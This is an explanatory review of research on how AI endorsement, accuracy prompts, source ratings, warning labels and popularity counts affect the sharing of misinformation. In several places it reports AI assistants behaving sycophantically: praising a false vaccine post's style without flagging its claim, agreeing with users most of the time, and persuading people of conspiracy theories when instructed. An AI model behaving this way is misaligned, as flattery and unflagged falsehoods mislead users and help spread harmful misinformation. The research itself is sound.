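# How AI endorsement of content affects whether people spread misinformation

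## What AI endorsement is and how its effect on sharing is measured

AI endorsement is any signal from an AI system that a piece of content is true, good or worth posting, such as an "accurate" label beneath a news headline or praise for a draft. Many people now ask AI systems to judge content. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, two AI accounts that answer users on X, between February and September 2025. An AI's approval could help a false claim spread, and its doubt or criticism could keep someone from posting something true.

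A user might write a short post falsely claiming that the HPV vaccine makes women infertile. Before publishing it, the user pastes it into a conversational AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, and asks, "Is this good?" The user could be asking whether the post is true, whether it is well written or whether to publish it, and the assistant may answer only one of these questions.

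The assistant might give an AI verdict, a stated judgment that the claim is true, false or uncertain. Verdicts can be wrong. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots, tested on 10 false claims in the news, repeated falsehoods more than 28% of the time. Hedged verdicts can also work as endorsements. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT accuracy labels on headlines raised participants' sharing intentions (their stated willingness to share). The effect was strongest with ambiguous labels such as "somewhat accurate". With these labels, people were nearly twice as likely to share headlines from their own political side as headlines from the other.

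The assistant might instead praise the style ("clear and punchy, strong opening line") and leave the vaccine claim alone. This still counts as AI endorsement, because the assistant is telling the user that the post is good, and a user who was wondering about the facts may take that as confirmation. Specific criticism bears on the post's truth if it points out that the infertility claim has no source, but not if it only says that the second sentence is too long. A general caution to check health claims before posting is close to what researchers call an accuracy prompt, a message that makes people think about accuracy without telling them which items are true. Finally, the assistant might only return a polished rewrite. The rewrite contains no approving words, but the user now has a better-written false post and may read the help itself as approval.

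Which of these replies the user gets depends partly on sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that a current model with no special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

### Believing and sharing

A user who accepts the assistant's correct judgment that the vaccine claim is false may still post it. Unfried and Priebe (2024), in *Who shares fake news on social media?*, showed 5,307 Facebook users in six African countries a false article linking a vaccine to infertility, then gave them a button to share it. Of the people who clicked, 37% rated the article at or below the midpoint of a five-point truth scale, which the researchers counted as spotting the misinformation. This is a loose measure because it includes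 people who chose the midpoint, and participants gave the rating after deciding whether to share. Even so, a good part of the sharing came from people who did not think the article was clearly true.

People also share things they are unsure about. *No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter about why they do this. About 37% said the item seemed interesting, and 38.3% wanted a second opinion on whether it was true. An AI assistant could in principle give that second opinion privately, which would reduce sharing even if the person ended up no more certain than before.

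In other cases people could recognize a falsehood but share it without thinking about whether it is true. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, review experiments in which one group rates the accuracy of headlines and another group says whether it would share them. Whether a headline is true has a large effect on the accuracy ratings but typically very little on the sharing answers. Pennycook and Rand attribute this gap largely to inattention. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* found a similar gap for headlines about the pandemic.

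The clearest case of a conversation with an AI affecting belief and sharing differently is in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In their fourth experiment, 1,272 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, wrote a mock social media post about it, and rated how likely they would be to share the post. They then talked with one of four leading models, instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and afterwards wrote and rated a post again. Belief rose by 23.2 points on a 100-point scale when Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory and fell by 17.1 points when it argued against. But the proportion of participants who would publish a post supporting the theory rose by only 8.8 percentage points after Claude promoted it, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. After debunking,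 across all four models, that proportion fell by 23.9 points. This difference between promotion and debunking persisted among participants whose private belief had not moved toward the AI's position.

The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where sharing something false can damage their reputation. That seems plausible, but the posts were hypothetical, and the models argued about a theory and never told anyone that a draft was good. The result gives some reason to doubt that AI approval raises sharing as much as it raises belief, but it is weak evidence about the effect of praising a post the user has already decided to write.

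An assistant's reply could affect sharing in several ways. For example, it could change whether people believe a claim, as a true-or-false verdict is meant to do, or draw their attention to accuracy, as a general caution might.

AI endorsement could also change the user's confidence. Naveed and Fain had people discuss policy questions with assistants that differed in how readily they agreed. People whose assistant was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement were more likely to become less confident than people who talked to the ordinary version, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often the two groups changed their opinions. AI can also increase confidence. In *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (2026), a small study of a tool that helps people turn a first reaction into a finished message, one participant felt more inclined to send a message because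 the tool had added concrete details, while another probably wouldn't have sent the result to anyone.

The fourth way is by making posting easier. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into small discussion groups on a mock forum and gave some of them a button that returned AI feedback on a draft comment. People posted the comment in over 89% of the cases where they used the button, but this is hard to interpret because someone who asks for feedback on a comment usually means to post it already. Comments got longer with each of the four AI tools in the experiment. The experiment did not test false content, so any effect on misinformation is an inference. If an assistant makes posting easier in general, it should also make posting false things easier, unless its feedback discourages it.

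### Sharing discernment

An assistant that made people share less of everything would reduce the spread of falsehoods, and a study that showed participants only false posts would record it as a success. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue for this reason that experiments should include true items as well, and should take discernment as the main outcome. For sharing, the definition is:

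sharing discernment = rate of sharing true items − rate of sharing false items

The same subtraction works for belief. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), for instance, subtracts the average believability of false claims from that of true ones, both rated on a 1–7 scale.

The figures below are invented. Each row represents a group of people. All the groups see the same mix of posts and differ only in the assistant they consult.

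| Group | True items shared | False items shared | Sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant (control) | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Assistant that doubts everything | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Assistant that objects only to false items | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Assistant that praises everything | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The doubting assistant cuts false sharing by 10 points, as much as the assistant that objects only to false items, but it also cuts true sharing by 10 points. The drop in true sharing is overcorrection, a fall in belief in, or sharing of, true content caused by an AI's doubt or criticism. The praising assistant causes amplification, an increase in the sharing of false content caused by an AI's approval or failure to object. Because it raises true sharing by the same amount, its discernment score is still 10 points, the same as the control group's, so the score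 alone doesn't show the amplification. Guay and colleagues make this point with two hypothetical interventions, and recommend that researchers report the effects on true and false items separately after calculating the discernment score.

Both definitions depend on the comparison with the control group. An assistant that edits the infertility post without commenting on its claim amplifies the claim only if more users publish the post than would have without an assistant. If the number is the same, the assistant hasn't helped spread the falsehood, though it has missed a chance to stop it.

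Researchers can also measure discernment by dividing the sharing rate for true items by the rate for false ones, instead of subtracting. This ratio is 1.33 in the control group and 1.5 with the doubting assistant, so by this measure the assistant helps a little. Guay and colleagues accept that ratios can be appropriate, and point out that true news is far more common than false news, which affects how many true posts go unshared for each false post stopped. If a feed holds 90 true posts and 10 false ones, a control-group member shares 36 true and 3 false. Someone with the doubting assistant shares 27 true and 2 false, so the assistant prevents nine true shares and one false one.

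Whether that trade-off is bad depends on how much harm the false post would have done. *Good news or bad news?* describes a milder, real case. High school students who read a prompt warning that positive content is more likely to be misinformation became less willing to share false items and slightly less willing to share true ones. The researchers call this acceptable because misinformation does more harm. That may be right, but the argument gets weaker the more true items there are for each false one. Overcorrection can also affect belief. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested strategies such as fact-checks and media literacy tips on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and concluded that they can make people more skeptical in general (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, 2024).

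A control group with 10 points of discernment is somewhat high compared with real experiments. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* pools many such experiments, measures sharing intentions on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimates baseline discernment at 0.053, or about 5 points. With a baseline that low, a modest change in points is a large percentage change.

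### What each kind of study can show

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to see an AI label, a warning or nothing, then ask what they would share. Random assignment lets researchers identify what caused a difference, but these experiments measure intentions to share, not actual sharing. *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys* (Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) compared the two for 67 political news items. Items that more survey participants said they would share also got more shares on Twitter, with a correlation of .44. Intentions therefore help predict which items spread. Because the comparison was between items, it cannot show whether a given person does what they said, or whether a treatment that lowers intentions also lowers sharing.

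In the vaccine study, 52.1% of participants said they were willing to share the false article, but 13.8% clicked to share it. The researchers may have widened this gap, because for ethical reasons they put several tedious steps before the share button. Survey questions can also affect the answers. Ziv Epstein, who ran experiments on this, told MIT News that asking about sharing and accuracy together can make people worse at telling true from false.

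Platform trials measure what people post. Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy (2025), in *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions*, note that real sharing rates are easy to count but are also affected by things other than the intervention. It can also be hard to get the intervention to people. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted 967,640 Twitter users with ads showing either a video about emotional manipulation or a control video. Because of the platform's privacy rules, only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw either video, and the researchers could not tell which users those were. They found no meaningful change in posting, which they attributed to the low exposure. They also found that analysing one hour, six hours or a day around the start of the campaign could produce significant effects in opposite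 directions, which is a good reason to fix the time window in advance. A trial of AI endorsement would also face an ethical problem, since someone would have to let an assistant approve false posts that real people might then publish.

Usage records cover what people do when no researcher intervenes. They can show how often users ask for a fact-check and what answer they get, but not what those users would have posted without the fact-check. Users' motives are also hard to infer. *Fact-check?* (2026) notes that some people who tag Grok under a post are mocking the post's author.

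Records of AI-assisted writing have the same weakness. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran an AI-text detector over 995,629 LinkedIn posts and followed some of the authors over time. Authors whose use of AI rose posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the period, while those whose use barely changed posted 5.7% less often. But authors whose use of AI fell also posted 4.5% more often, so the increase may not be due to AI making it easier to post. People who are changing how they write may simply be more active.

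Formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions. The feed of 90 true and 10 false posts is a very small formal model. If the feed had 50 of each, the doubting assistant would prevent five true shares and five false ones, a much better ratio than the nine true shares it prevents for every false one in the original feed. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but we need data to know what proportion of the posts people bring to an assistant are false.

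## Experiments on prompts to think about accuracy

An accuracy prompt doesn't tell people which posts are true, so if it makes them share relatively fewer false ones, they could probably already recognize some of those as false. This fits the inattention account, which holds that most people don't want to share falsehoods but often aren't thinking about accuracy when they decide what to share. In their review, Pennycook and Rand attribute this inattention to the way people use social media, where they scroll quickly, news is mixed in with family photos and cat videos, and every post carries a count of likes and shares that draws attention to how other people will react.

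### The limited-attention model

Pennycook, Epstein and Mosleh (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, turned this account into a mathematical model. The value a person expects to get from sharing a post x is

U(x) = −a₁β_F F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + a_kβ_kC_k(x)

F(x) is how false or misleading the post is, and the C terms are its other features, such as how funny it is or how well it fits the person's politics. Each β is a lasting preference. β_F is how much the person dislikes sharing falsehoods, and the other βs are how much they care about the other features. Each a is 1 if the person is currently paying attention to that feature and 0 otherwise. People can attend to only some features at once, so at any moment some of the a's are 0. The higher U(x) is, the more likely the person is to share the post.

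To illustrate with the false post about the HPV vaccine and invented numbers, suppose a person can attend to two of three features, and their βs are 3 for falsity, 2 for political fit and 1 for shock value. The false post scores 1 on all three. An equally appealing true post scores 0 on falsity and 1 on the other two.

| What the person attends to | Value of sharing the false post | Value of sharing the true post |
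|---|---|---|
| Politics and shock value | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Accuracy and politics | −3 + 2 = −1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Accuracy and shock value | −3 + 1 = −2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

This person cares more about accuracy than about anything else, yet will probably share the false post if accuracy doesn't come to mind. An accuracy prompt makes the lower two rows more likely without changing the βs. The true post is still worth sharing, but it loses some of its value because the person considers accuracy in place of one of the post's attractions.

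Under the model, AI praise could also do harm. An assistant that calls the vaccine post "clear and punchy" draws attention to its style, which might distract the user from its accuracy. This is an inference, because Pennycook and colleagues built the model to explain why people share news.

The main rival account is that people knowingly share falsehoods. In the model, these people have a low β_F. If it were 0.5 in the example, the false post would still be worth 1.5 to someone attending to accuracy and politics, and a prompt would probably not stop them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, cites evidence that people will spread things they know to be false if they expect social rewards or find them interesting or entertaining. Extreme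 partisans may do it to help their own side or hurt the other. Another possibility is that people are confused about what is true. Someone who believes the vaccine claim sees F(x) as zero, so paying attention to accuracy won't change their decision.

Accuracy prompts work in many experiments, which they shouldn't do if either rival account is the whole story. Other results also support the inattention account. Researchers who fitted the model to data from these experiments found that the average participant disliked sharing inaccurate news at least as much as they liked sharing news that suited their politics, but often failed to consider accuracy. Pennycook and Rand report that prompts did not change how important people said accuracy was to them, and that asking people how funny or entertaining headlines were, instead of how accurate, did not improve what they shared.

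Prompts reduced sharing more for headlines that looked less plausible, with a correlation of about .76 across 15 experiments. This is what we would expect if people share misinformation because of inattention, since thinking about accuracy can only help if the person can see that something is wrong. It also means that a prompt should do little to reduce sharing of a convincing false post.

Some people may still share misinformation knowingly. *Moral deliberation reduces people's intentions to share headlines* reports that getting people to deliberate about the ethics of sharing reduced their intentions to share fake news, especially fake news that suited their politics, and increased their intentions to share real news. The effect was mediated by people's moral judgments, which suggests that how wrong it seems to share a falsehood can also be changed. In the model, that would be a change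 in β_F. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that they can't tell whether their surveys include "super-spreaders", the small number of users who share a very large amount of misinformation. The inattention account could be least accurate for these users.

### How large the effect is

In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022), Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. The most common prompt asked people to rate the accuracy of one neutral headline before the main task. Others asked how important it was to share only accurate news, showed a 30-second video or gave a few digital literacy tips. Participants then said how likely they would be to share each of a series of true and false headlines, and their answers were scored from 0 to 1.

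| Average sharing intention | False headlines | True headlines | Difference (discernment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

The pooled estimates differ slightly from these averages because the researchers calculated each one separately. Discernment rose by 0.038 from a baseline of 0.053, a 72% improvement. Intentions to share false headlines fell by 0.034 from a baseline of 0.341, a 10% reduction. Intentions to share true headlines did not change significantly.

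The 72% and the 10% describe almost the same change, a drop of between three and four hundredths of the scale in people's willingness to share false headlines. The 72% is large because it compares the change with the starting gap between true and false headlines, which was very small. If that gap had been 0.20, the same 0.038 would have been a 19% improvement. The 10% compares the change with how willing people were to share false headlines at the start, so it is a better guide to how much less false content they would pass on. Even after a prompt, people were about three-quarters as willing to share false headlines as true ones.

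The starting gap, and so a figure like 72%, also depends partly on how researchers word the question. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, noticed that well-known experiments had asked whether a claim was accurate "to the best of your knowledge", but whether people "would consider" sharing a story, which prompts less scrutiny. In their first experiment, 451 people, mostly German students, answered either an accuracy question or a sharing question in one of the two wordings. The wording made no difference to how well people told true from false when they were asked about accuracy, but those asked about sharing did better with "to the best of your knowledge". People were still better overall at judging accuracy than at sharing accurately, so wording explains only part of the gap. Bell and Buchner take the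 result as support for the inattention account, since a few words were enough to shift people's focus.

Pennycook and Rand pooled only their own group's experiments, which let them include every relevant study whatever its result and analyze them all in the same way. The estimate therefore doesn't suffer from unpublished failures, but it comes entirely from the group that proposed the idea. The effect was also larger among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, than in more representative samples, where discernment rose by 0.030.

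More prompting seemed to work better. Rating a single headline reduced sharing of false headlines by 8.2%, while combining that with more ratings or other prompts reduced it by 16.5%. The two figures come from partly different experiments, so the comparison is rough.

### When users vouch for a post themselves

A prompt can also ask the user to take a position. *I Think This News Is Accurate* (Capraro and Celadin, 2022) tested a share button labeled with the paper's title. In the first study, 550 Americans saw 24 headlines, half of them false, and said whether they would consider sharing each one. Compared with an ordinary button, the endorsement button lowered sharing of false headlines by 7.7 percentage points and raised sharing of true ones by 16.3 points. Total sharing did not change significantly. A button reading "Remember that it could be fake news" had no significant effect on either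 kind of headline.

Two more studies, each with about 550 people, used a scrolling feed in which participants could like a headline, share it, do both or do neither. The endorsement button lowered sharing of false headlines by 8.9 points in one study and 13.3 in the other. It raised sharing of true headlines by 6.7 and 6.3 points, though the second increase was not quite statistically significant.

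The third study also included a button that read "Think if this news is accurate", which mentions accuracy but doesn't ask the user to vouch for anything. This button lowered sharing of false news by 9.7 points, which was not significantly different from the endorsement button's effect, but it did not change sharing of true news. So most of the drop in sharing false news seems to come from thinking about accuracy, and the rise in sharing true news from the endorsement.

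Capraro and Celadin argue that endorsing a headline makes people consider their decisions more carefully. A fourth study hid the names of the news sources and got the same main results, so people weren't relying only on the outlet's reputation. Another explanation is that the button changes what a click means. Someone who wouldn't normally share a headline they think is true but dull might still click a button that says it is accurate. This could be why sharing of true headlines rose more than twice as much in the first study, where people had to answer yes or no to every headline, as in the feeds, where they could scroll past.

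In these experiments, users have to judge the content themselves, and the button states their own endorsement. When an AI labels an item "accurate", users may share it without forming a view. The gain in discernment from self-endorsement is therefore no reason to expect the same from AI endorsement. The experiments do suggest that an assistant could ask users whether they think a draft is accurate before helping them polish it. It is uncertain how well this would work with people's own posts, since the participants were responding to headlines that someone else had written.

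### Trials on social media platforms

The first test of accuracy prompts on real sharing was small. According to Pennycook and Rand, researchers used bot accounts to follow Twitter users who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that publish misleading content. They sent users who followed back a private message asking them to rate the accuracy of one headline. Over the next 24 hours, these users shared news from more trustworthy sources.

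The preprint *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports two much larger trials that delivered the prompts as advertisements.

A team at Meta ran the first trial in early 2023 on 33 million Facebook users. Users in the treatment group saw an average of 3.2 accuracy ads over three weeks, and the control group saw ordinary ads in the same slots. The team counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own classifier had flagged it. In the hour after the first ad, users who had shared misinformation in the previous week were 2.6% less likely to share any than similar users in the control group. These previous sharers made up 6.5% of the sample, and the ads had no detectable effect on everyone else. The ads also had no significant effect on the number of other posts people shared. Over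 the full three weeks, the team found no significant effect on the sharing of misinformation, even among the previous sharers.

The second trial tested whether more frequent prompts would have a longer-lasting effect. An academic team showed Twitter users about three accuracy ads a day for at least eight days, rotating 50 videos so that people wouldn't start ignoring them. The 75,763 users in the main analysis had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, tweets about the "deep state" or hashtags linked to an anti-vaccination protest in Ottawa. The treatment group shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group, and the effect did not fade during the campaign.

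The 3.7% reduction is for the whole treatment group, only about 60% of whom saw any of the ads. Assuming the whole effect came from these users, the researchers estimate a 6.3% reduction among them.

The Twitter result depends on who is in the sample. A fourth experiment, with 81,290 less active users who had not shared low-quality links recently, found no significant effect. Pooling all four experiments gives a reduction of about 0.8%, which is also not significant. Lin and colleagues argue that a prompt can't reduce misinformation among people who weren't going to share any. That is reasonable, particularly since the Facebook trial showed the same pattern. But the ads also did not significantly change the proportion of users' tweets that were low quality, which is harder to dismiss. The outcome measures were rough too. For most users, the researchers counted any link to a low-rated site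 as low-quality content, whether or not the article was true, and for the Canadian users, they counted protest hashtags.

These effects are smaller than the 10% from the survey experiments, as expected, because people scroll past ads, and flags and site ratings misclassify many posts. A caution from an AI assistant would be harder to miss because it would come in a reply the user had asked for. But the Facebook effect faded quickly, which suggests that the assistant would need to give the caution close to when the user posts, and repeat it.

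### Other countries and mixed feeds

Most of this work took place in the United States, but *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2023) used a Messenger chatbot to survey Facebook users recruited through ads. The researchers first tried 40 combinations of interventions on 4,761 people, using an algorithm that increasingly gave participants whatever had worked best for similar earlier participants. They then tested the most promising interventions on 10,531 new participants.

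Without any intervention, people wanted to share 67.9% of the true posts about COVID-19 and 46.6% of the false ones. An accuracy prompt lowered the figure for false posts by 2.3 points, or 4.9%, and did not significantly change the figure for true posts. Discernment, measured as the gap between the two figures, rose by about 3 points, close to the result of the American meta-analysis. But these participants started with a gap of 21 points, so the improvement was only about 15%.

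The trial also gives some support to the confusion account. The researchers used data from the first stage to predict who would benefit more from Facebook's tips for spotting false news than from an accuracy prompt. This group made up about a fifth of participants and was less digitally literate on average. In the second stage, its members wanted to share 49.0% of false posts after the tips and 55.5% after the prompt. Telling them to think about accuracy may not have been enough, because they needed help judging it.

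Another limitation of the survey experiments is that they usually show people only news headlines. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* reports a test in a more realistic feed, where 24 headlines appeared among 48 social posts. Accuracy prompts improved the quality of the news people shared but had no effect on their sharing of social posts or on likes. The result for likes matters on a real platform because likes can help a false post reach more people even if nobody shares it.

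### Failed replications and better alternatives

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, an early experiment, found that rating the accuracy of a single headline nearly tripled sharing discernment. Later results have been weaker. According to van der Linden and colleagues, a team led by Jon Roozenbeek, who also co-wrote the consensus statement, initially failed to replicate the experiment and found a small effect only after collecting more data. The effect also seemed to wear off after a few headlines. The meta-analysis found no decay, but its survey sessions were short, and Pennycook and Rand themselves see little reason to expect a change in attention to last long.

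Researchers also disagree about whether prompts work on conservatives. The consensus statement cites a study in which they had no effect on American conservatives or Spanish far-right voters, and CREST's *Why do people share false political information online* reports that a reanalysis of earlier data suggests the same. In the 20 pooled experiments, however, prompts were reliably less effective for Republicans only in the Mechanical Turk samples, and the Twitter trial found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. I don't think this evidence clearly favors either side. Prompts probably have some effect on the average conservative, and less on people who share a falsehood because it expresses who they are.

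Accuracy prompts may also slightly reduce sharing of true headlines, which would be a mild form of overcorrection. *Facilitating better sharing quality of COVID-related headlines* (Plank, 2026), a short reanalysis, concludes that accuracy prompts and literacy tips both make people less likely to share COVID-19 headlines, "especially if they are false". This implies some drop for true headlines as well.

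Several other interventions also improve what people share. *Combating misinformation*, a "megastudy" with 33,233 American participants, tested nine interventions in the same setting with true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. A wide variety of them improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. These interventions work through different psychological mechanisms, so inattention is unlikely to be the only problem.

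Prompting people to think about accuracy may still partly explain why some other interventions work. *Unbundling Digital Media Literacy Tips* (2026) tested tips separately and found that nearly every tip improved sharing discernment, but only those about a post's source made people better at judging accuracy. Many of the tips seem to have changed what people shared without teaching them to recognize falsehoods, much as an accuracy prompt does.

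*Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing* (Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy prompts directly with three alternatives. Warning labels and media literacy tips substantially improved the quality of the news people shared. Cues about social norms had a smaller effect, and accuracy prompts had only "subtle benefits". This ranking held across people of different ages and politics, and across more and less believable headlines.

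Warning labels tell people which items to distrust, which gives them an advantage in this comparison, but someone has to check the items first. The ranking also doesn't hold everywhere. In Kenya and Nigeria, fact-check labels on false posts had no detectable effect on sharing, while the accuracy prompt had a small effect.

To find out how the interventions worked, Gollwitzer and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally that starts between two limits, "share" and "don't share". As the person takes in the headline, the tally drifts toward one of the limits, with some random movement, and the person decides when it reaches one. If someone is already inclined to share, the tally starts closer to the "share" limit. If someone is cautious, the limits are further apart, so they need more evidence to decide.

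In this experiment, warning labels made people lean toward sharing the better items before they had weighed the content. Literacy tips acted later in the decision, helping people process the headline's content better and making them more cautious about deciding. An incorrect warning could therefore put someone off a true story before they had properly considered it, whereas tips rely more on the reader's own judgment.

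## Experiments on source ratings, warnings and popularity counts

Accuracy prompts leave people to work out for themselves which posts are false. A source cue is information about who published, rated, checked or liked an item, which people can use to judge it. It can be as vague as a count of likes or as direct as a fact-checker's "FALSE" label. AI endorsement is another cue of this kind, so the effects of these human cues are a useful comparison.

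### Popularity counts

People like posts for many reasons, so a like is poor evidence that a post is true. A large number of likes can still give the impression that many people found the post credible.

*Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) studied the effect of popularity counts using Fakey, an online game that imitates a social media feed. Over 19 months, about 8,600 players saw about 120,000 news articles, half of them from low-credibility sites, each with a randomly generated number of likes and shares. When an article from a low-credibility site showed a higher number, players liked or shared it more often and chose to fact-check it less often. The rank correlations with the number shown were 0.97 for liking or sharing and −0.97 for fact-checking, compared with 0.66 and −0.62 for mainstream articles.

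The researchers calculated these very high correlations from averages, after grouping articles by the size of the number shown. A rank correlation measures how consistently the averages rise from one group to the next, so a tiny but steady rise would produce as high a correlation as a steep one. Players also earned points for liking or sharing mainstream articles and for fact-checking the others. Some may have used the number to guess which kind of article they were seeing, which is a different task from deciding what to share with friends.

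In *How many others have shared this?* (Epstein, Lin and colleagues, 2022), 628 Americans scrolled through a mock feed of 120 posts. One group saw random counts of likes and shares, and the other saw no counts, a comparison the game did not include. In the group with counts, higher numbers made people more likely to share both true and false posts, but the effect was small. People shared about 5% of posts, and each step up the researchers' logarithmic scale of share counts added about 0.7 percentage points.

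People who saw counts did not share significantly more news overall than people who saw none, but the gap between their sharing of true and false news was 1.5 points wider. Showing counts therefore improved discernment, even though the numbers were random. This fits poorly with the idea in Pennycook and Rand's review that like counts distract people from accuracy. Perhaps visible counts remind people that others will see what they share and might think less of them if it is false, but the experiment did not test this.

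On a real platform, each share raises the count, so if high counts attract more shares, a false post with an early lead can keep gaining. Avram and colleagues point out that disinformation campaigns use fake accounts to create that lead.

Other experiments also suggest likes have a small effect. *How might a dislike option affect how people evaluate and engage*, a preprint covering three experiments with 1,084 participants, reports that likes slightly raised belief and sharing intentions, while dislikes had no detectable effect on sharing intentions. Tang and Millet (2026), in *Examining the influence of social media cues and platform perceptions*, found that high or low popularity made no significant difference to how well people told real posts from fake ones. But their 271 participants judged posts rather than deciding what to share, and a sample that small could easily miss a small effect.

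A count may be more useful if it reflects a judgment about accuracy. Researchers tested prompts on 1,051 American adults, using cues such as the number of users who had flagged a post. The ASCO Post's *Social Cue Prompts Reduce Sharing of Cancer Treatment Misinformation* reports that these prompts may reduce sharing.

### Ratings of the source

A rating of the publisher is indirect evidence about an item, but better evidence than a like count. In *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023) tested ratings of news outlets, from one to five stars, in a preregistered experiment. The 1,627 American participants said how likely they would be to share each of 24 headlines, half of them false. A control group saw no ratings. The other two groups saw the outlet's rating on half of the headlines. Eight professional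 fact-checkers supplied the ratings for one group, and 970 laypeople supplied them for the other.

The table shows how sharing intentions differed from the control group's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Headlines | Fact-checkers' ratings | Laypeople's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a rating | −0.084 | −0.042 |
| False, without a rating | −0.064 | −0.035 |
| True, with a rating | +0.006 | +0.011 |
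| True, without a rating | −0.019 | −0.002 |

All the reductions for false headlines were statistically significant, and none of the changes for true headlines were. Discernment rose by 0.090 for headlines with a fact-checkers' rating, more than twice the 0.038 rise from accuracy prompts in the pooled American experiments.

People also shared fewer of the false headlines that had no rating. Celadin and colleagues think that seeing ratings on other headlines reminded people to consider accuracy. Discernment for unrated headlines rose by 0.045 and 0.033, close to the effect of an accuracy prompt, which supports this explanation. However, they had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

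All the false headlines in this experiment came from sites known for fabricating or grossly distorting news, and all the true ones came from highly reliable outlets, so the ratings could hardly mislead anyone. But when a reliable outlet gets a story wrong, a five-star rating makes a false story look credible. This risk appeared in Tang and Millet's experiment, where a credible source made people better at recognizing real posts but worse at recognizing fake ones.

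Ratings can also apply to users. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* describes a simulated social network with 415 American participants. For some of them, every account, including their own, displayed a credibility score from 0 to 100. A participant's own score tended to fall when they liked or shared false posts and rise when they liked or shared true ones. Participants with scores liked and shared false posts less than those without, but the groups did not differ significantly on true posts. The other accounts' scores were a weak guide to the truth, averaging 42 for false posts and 55 for true ones. Every post also had comments that correctly confirmed or refuted it. Much of the effect therefore probably came from people protecting their own reputation, which Costello and colleagues also suggested as the reason people are cautious about posting conspiracy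 theories.

### Fact-checkers' warnings

Warning labels apply to individual items rather than publishers. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, some of whom saw warnings on a high proportion of the false posts. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%, compared with 10% for accuracy prompts.

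Even among those who most distrusted fact-checkers, warnings reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. Distrust seems to have weakened the effect on belief more than on sharing, possibly because people who reject a warning may still worry about what friends will think if they share the post.

People's opinions of labels may therefore be a poor guide to how they respond. *Journalistic interventions matter* (Jia and Lee, 2024) reports a survey of 1,003 American adults, who rated fact-checkers' labels the most effective, at 4.24 on a seven-point scale, and labels from other users the least, at 3.88. Republicans rated every kind of label lower than Democrats did. The survey did not measure whether any of the labels changed what people shared.

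### The implied truth effect

Fact-checkers can check only a fraction of what people post, so most false posts carry no warning. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, proposed that when some items have warnings, people see the remaining items as more likely to be true. They showed with a formal model that this can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a person thinks an item has a probability p of being true before seeing whether it has a warning, and believes that fact-checkers check a proportion c of items. If fact-checkers make no mistakes (the full model allows for some), the probability that an item without a warning is true is

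p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If half of all items are true and fact-checkers check three-quarters of all items, a missing warning raises the probability that an item is true from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 80%. The effect should disappear if fact-checkers also label the true items they have checked, because a missing label then means only that nobody has checked the item.

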